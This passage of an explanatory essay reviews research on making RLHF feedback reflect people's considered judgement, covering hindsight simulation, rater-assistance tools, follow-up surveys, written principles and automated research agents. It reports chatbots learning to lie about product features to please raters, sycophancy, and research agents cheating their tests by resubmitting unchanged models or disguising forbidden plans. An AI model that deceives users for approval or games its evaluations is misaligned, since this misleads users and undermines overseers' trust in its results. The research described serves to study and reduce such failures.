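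Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage risky answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit such answers and used best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained the reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Increasing n barely changed the share of risky answers. The reward model was therefore less biased towards risky answers than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't reliably prevent them.

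The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who bring personal troubles to Claude may rate more generously, although the researchers found the same pattern within every subject area. They studied one company's assistant and could not follow users across conversations. In the reward-model test, the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical answers differently, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

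### Deference, hindsight and paternalism

High ratings for risky conversations may partly reflect a reasonable wish to leave some decisions to others. Sharma and colleagues accept that a lasting human desire to defer could explain their result. Patients rely on doctors, and drivers who use satellite navigation lose little by not knowing how to navigate by the stars. Someone who hates writing to their landlord may be glad, now and in ten years, that Claude wrote the letter. The researchers consider such deference harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person would disown. Their measure of potential cannot separate harmful deference from harmless deference, so the above-average ratings do not prove that users approved of something bad for them.

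Later judgement is also flawed, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome was largely luck. Suppose one piece of advice has an 80% chance of gaining 10 units of benefit and a 20% chance of losing 5, while a cautious alternative always gains 3. The bolder advice gains 7 units on average, but if people approve whenever they come out ahead, it earns 80% approval and the cautious advice earns 100%. Training on those verdicts would teach the model to give the cautious advice, even though it benefits people less on average.

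People's later ratings reflect considered judgement only if they have learned something relevant in the meantime. Most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs showed no regret. Throughout the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic group rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt increasingly understood. A developer who used three weeks of satisfaction scores instead of immediate ratings would still have chosen the sycophantic model. Longer observation can help, though, since Kirk and colleagues' participants revised their early enthusiasm.

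The hardest objection is that acting on someone's supposed deeper wishes can mean overriding what they ask for. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones, but a person might reject that assumption. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort and no analysis, and may be right to. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood, which is a real benefit.

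That choice followed only three exchanges with each model, so it too reflected immediate approval. But dismissing it on those grounds alone would be presumptuous, because a developer that decides users ought to want challenge is replacing their preferences with its own. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI model that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

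The objection has less force against giving people information. A model can point out how a friend might see the quarrel and still help write the angry message if the user wants to send it. This also fits considered preference, which is the person's own view and not the developer's. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the ideal host readily refills the salad but does not ban chips.

More information does not resolve every case, because one person's wishes can conflict. A user might calmly ask an assistant to challenge them whenever they are angry, and then, when angry, tell it to stop. The assistant could follow the earlier instruction because the user had considered it, or the later one because it is what the user wants now. More accurate ratings would not settle which instruction should prevail.

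## Collecting feedback that reflects considered judgement

In many cases, though, a person's wishes do not conflict, and they would change their rating if they learned how the advice turned out. Better reward models cannot supply that knowledge, so developers would have to change what raters know when they rate, or choose different raters.

### Foresight and hindsight

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people come to harm for the sake of a rating would be wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

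It rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U be the benefit a person gets from what happens afterwards:

foresight value = the average of U, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = the average of U, given what a simulator predicts about the world

Ordinary RLHF rewards the foresight value, because a rater who judges a conversation when it ends has to guess what will follow. The model can raise this value just by making the person more optimistic. The simulator does not see the conversation, so a false claim doesn't affect its predictions. The conversation can change the hindsight value only by changing what the person does next, so the model has to lead people to better decisions to raise it.

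Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot says so, the shopper leaves with nothing and gets a benefit of 0. If it claims that one of them has 8K, the shopper expects a benefit of 1 but gets −1. The lie therefore scores 1 point higher than the truth on foresight value and 1 point lower on hindsight value. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy's odds of lying would be the starting model's odds multiplied by 7.4 under the foresight reward, or divided by 7.4 under the hindsight reward.

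Even an inaccurate simulator removes the model's incentive to mislead the shopper, because the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the model said. Those mistakes can still make the reward wrong in other ways.

Liang and colleagues also work out how much of the future a rater needs to see. They assume that a benefit arriving t steps later counts for γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is below 1. If the rater sees only the first N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

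γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible benefit in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50. A long enough preview is therefore almost as good as seeing everything. But this follows partly from the discounting, which makes a harm 50 steps away count for only 0.5% as much as the same harm now. Someone whose career suffers years later because of bad advice might weigh it differently.

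### The shopping experiment

The main test was a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. A customer chooses among three options, each with eight features. Only the chatbot can see the list of features, which leaves some unspecified. The customer has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the chatbot for advice, and then buys one or leaves.

In ordinary RLHF, a judge compares this visit with a visit to a second store and picks the one with better service. In hindsight training, the customer first learns whether the purchase meets the requirement, and the judge takes this into account. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. In a version called oracle hindsight, the judge gets full information about the outcome.

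The researchers scored each visit by its true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase does not meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid, if the purchase meets it

In one case, a customer was choosing among three televisions. A had 8K and cost $1,860, B cost $1,010 with no resolution specified, and C had 8K and cost $1,438. Buying C scored 1, buying A scored 0.77 (1,438/1,860), leaving without buying scored 0, and buying B scored −1 if it turned out not to have 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

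No people took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customer and the outcomes and served as the judge. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task, which the researchers used to train chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When they trained the smaller chatbot with PPO on immediate feedback, its satisfaction rating averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility averaged −0.71. With partial hindsight, the averages were 0.41 and 0.18. Replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulator need not be very accurate. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advising.

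Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the 8-billion-parameter chatbot with 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

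| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, with the worse one slightly ahead. Those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the ordinary chatbot, but they did for the hindsight-trained one, probably because people were no longer rating false claims.

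The study is good evidence that hindsight training improved the advice in this shop. It does not show that ratings from people would train a model equally well, because the training feedback came from a simulated judge. In a separate check, the judge chose the same store as most people in all ten scenarios, but that is a small sample. Participants also finished the session in about five minutes, so their later rating reflects learning that they had been wrong about a product, not weeks of living with it. The models were small, and the outcomes, such as whether a television has 8K, were unusually easy to define.

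Partial hindsight also left the chatbot a way to mislead customers. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, and the list did not specify whether option C did. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A qualified, and the customer bought it. If C lacks adjustable racks, this purchase scores 0.81, but the customer would be satisfied, because with partial hindsight they never learn that B was cheaper. With oracle hindsight they would, but people seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

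The method is much harder to apply to personal advice. For a plan to confront a manager, the simulator would have to predict how the manager would react and what that would mean to the employee. The model's claims can also change the standards the rater uses to judge the outcome, even though the simulator predicts that outcome without relying on them. If a chatbot has convinced someone that a friend was at fault, that person may take the end of the friendship as proof. A developer who instead simulated a person with different views would again face the problem of overriding what users want.

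Hindsight training improved honesty but reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a test of how often answers shift to suit a user's stated preferences, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.5%, the ordinary RLHF version 70.0% and the hindsight-trained version 66.7%. Conversely, a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs would not have stopped the chatbot from inventing features, because the customers had no belief for it to agree with.

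### Helping raters find errors

Raters can find some errors from the answer alone if they have enough time or help. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating screen that splits two long answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar ones. In a study with 160 people, the screen raised raters' accuracy by about 5%, and raters who were unsure of their choice benefited most. It also added 18 seconds to the average comparison, which would come to 500 hours over 100,000 comparisons.

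"Accuracy" here means agreement with the choices recorded in HH-RLHF. Those choices tend to favour answers that agree with the user, so matching them more often does not necessarily mean judging better. Shi and colleagues also consider the screen unsuitable for judging tone or coherence, because it breaks up the text.

Fact-checking allows a firmer test. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models that careful raters had labelled as accurate or inaccurate. For each sentence, an AI model searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

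The AI judged sentences correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

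Showing raters more of the AI's work did not reliably help them. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for raters without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters who worked alone. Showing quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

In a later round, after practice had raised the accuracy of individual raters working alone from 75.1% to 82.7%, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. A company that assists its raters would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still works.

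AI models can also write critiques that point out flaws in an answer. Jain and colleagues cite research in which one such model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. If that is typical, critiques improve human ratings mainly by bringing them closer to the AI's, and raters will share the AI's errors.

This kind of assistance addresses raters' mistakes about an answer, but an accurate answer can still be bad for the person who follows it. Such assistance also assumes that raters have an opinion to express. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions without holding any real view, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. In their analysis of RLHF data, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's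 judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Filtering out inconsistent raters takes little effort, but consistency is only a weak sign of reflection, since a person can reliably repeat an unexamined opinion. Filtering may also exclude people who are inconsistent because they find the question difficult.

### Asking again later

The most direct way to learn what people think of advice after they have acted on it is to ask them again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks users again during their ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

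When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompts the user to rate it. It then monitors the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation after a request for travel advice. When it finds one, it shows the user the earlier conversation and prompts them for a new rating. It also requests permission to share the list of websites visited in between, which stays on the user's computer until then.

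Eight people used BITE for two weeks. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32. One participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, based on ChatGPT's description, and then learned that the policy no longer existed.

Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, the only statistically significant change among the five qualities reported. With five independent tests, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about a fifth of the time, so the study is better evidence that the method is practical than of how ratings change. Homework made up 69% of the conversations. An email is also only a rough sign that someone acted on advice, and many consequences take longer than two weeks to appear. The repeated questions may also have changed people's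 judgement, since they made one participant more critical of flattering answers.

Follow-ups are feasible on a larger scale. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their 2,302 participants for the follow-up survey, but those people had signed up for a study. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that long studies lose participants, raise concerns about surveillance and attract only people willing to have their conversations recorded. Participants may also talk to an AI differently when they know researchers are watching.

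One way to ask people fewer questions would be to estimate their well-being from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues support developing such estimates but describe them as weak approximations that need careful validation. Using such an estimate as a reward would add another imperfect model for the policy to exploit.

No one in these studies trained a model on the later ratings, and doing so would be difficult. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points out that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into a frequent training signal. If a user has 100 conversations in a month and then reports feeling worse, developers can't tell from the report which conversation was responsible.

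Comparing groups of users who had different versions of a model avoids this problem but requires many people. A common rule of thumb is that each of two groups needs 16/d² people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If the difference falls from 0.5 just after a conversation to 0.1 at the follow-up, each group needs 1,600 people instead of 64. The result would also apply only to the model as a whole, whereas RLHF needs judgements of thousands of individual answers. The developer might also have replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

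The developer must also decide what to ask people. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions did. This advantage shrank with repeated use and brought no lasting benefit. Even when the developer measures mood, health and satisfaction with the AI at the same time, a different model can score best on each.

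### Written principles in place of ratings

Giving raters more facts and more time will not help if they would still reward something the developer wants to avoid, such as telling people they are right. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives most of these judgements to a language model instead. People write a set of principles, the model compares answers according to them, and its choices train the reward model. People can write a principle directly against flattering the user, which no individual comparison can express.

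This is cheap to repeat, and Liang and colleagues cite research in which training on AI feedback gave results similar to training on human feedback, though similar results can include the same kinds of faults. In the shopping experiment, the judge was also an AI model, and chatbots trained on its immediate verdicts learned to make false claims. Written principles can correct the criteria a judge applies, but this judge saw only the conversation and not the hidden features, so it could not have identified the false claims even under a strict principle of honesty.

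A company that writes the principles makes its own considered judgement the standard, and that judgement may differ from the user's. A principle of encouraging people to see the other side of a quarrel might help most users but be wrong for someone leaving an abusive partner. Wording that seems harmless can also have unintended effects, as when the rubrics for supportiveness rewarded validation. Jain and colleagues argue that people will have to stay involved because human values keep changing, and an AI judge cannot know what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

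### Automating the search for remedies

Once a failure has a reliable test, AI systems can do much of the work of reducing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had research agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

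For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores on three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

and combined the tests using the geometric mean. An agent that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so it could not succeed by ignoring one of them. The rules excluded methods that significantly reduced general ability, used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.

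The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the researchers' best. However, the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The main text reports figures only from single runs that tested parts of the set-up. In the complete versions of those runs, the agents closed 23–29% of the gap, so measured sycophancy fell, but most of it remained.

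The tests defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, so they covered only questions with a known answer. They did not cover, for example, a user who wants to hear that they were right to quarrel with a friend. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no test, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in earlier models to measure. Even a well-known failure can be missing from a developer's release tests, as sycophancy was from OpenAI's in April 2025.

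Before such agents could work on an unmeasured failure, someone would have to notice it and collect examples. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier systems to forecast which failures the next one will have. They also propose software that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. The agents would need more than one test, because the methods they developed against a single test did not generalise.

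The tests would also have to be fast. Trying 150 methods one after another, each with a three-week follow-up with users, would take more than eight years. Agents would need a quick way to predict how people will later judge an answer, and simulating the outcome is one candidate. Researchers would first have to show that judgements based on simulated outcomes match those real people make weeks later, which the shopping experiment did not test.

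They would then have to keep checking, because agents can exploit a substitute just as a policy exploits a reward model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that chance would raise its score, but some agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. A second AI system detected the cheating by comparing the agents' actions with explicit rules. For considered preference, the equivalent check would be a new round of follow-ups with people whose earlier answers were not used to build the test.
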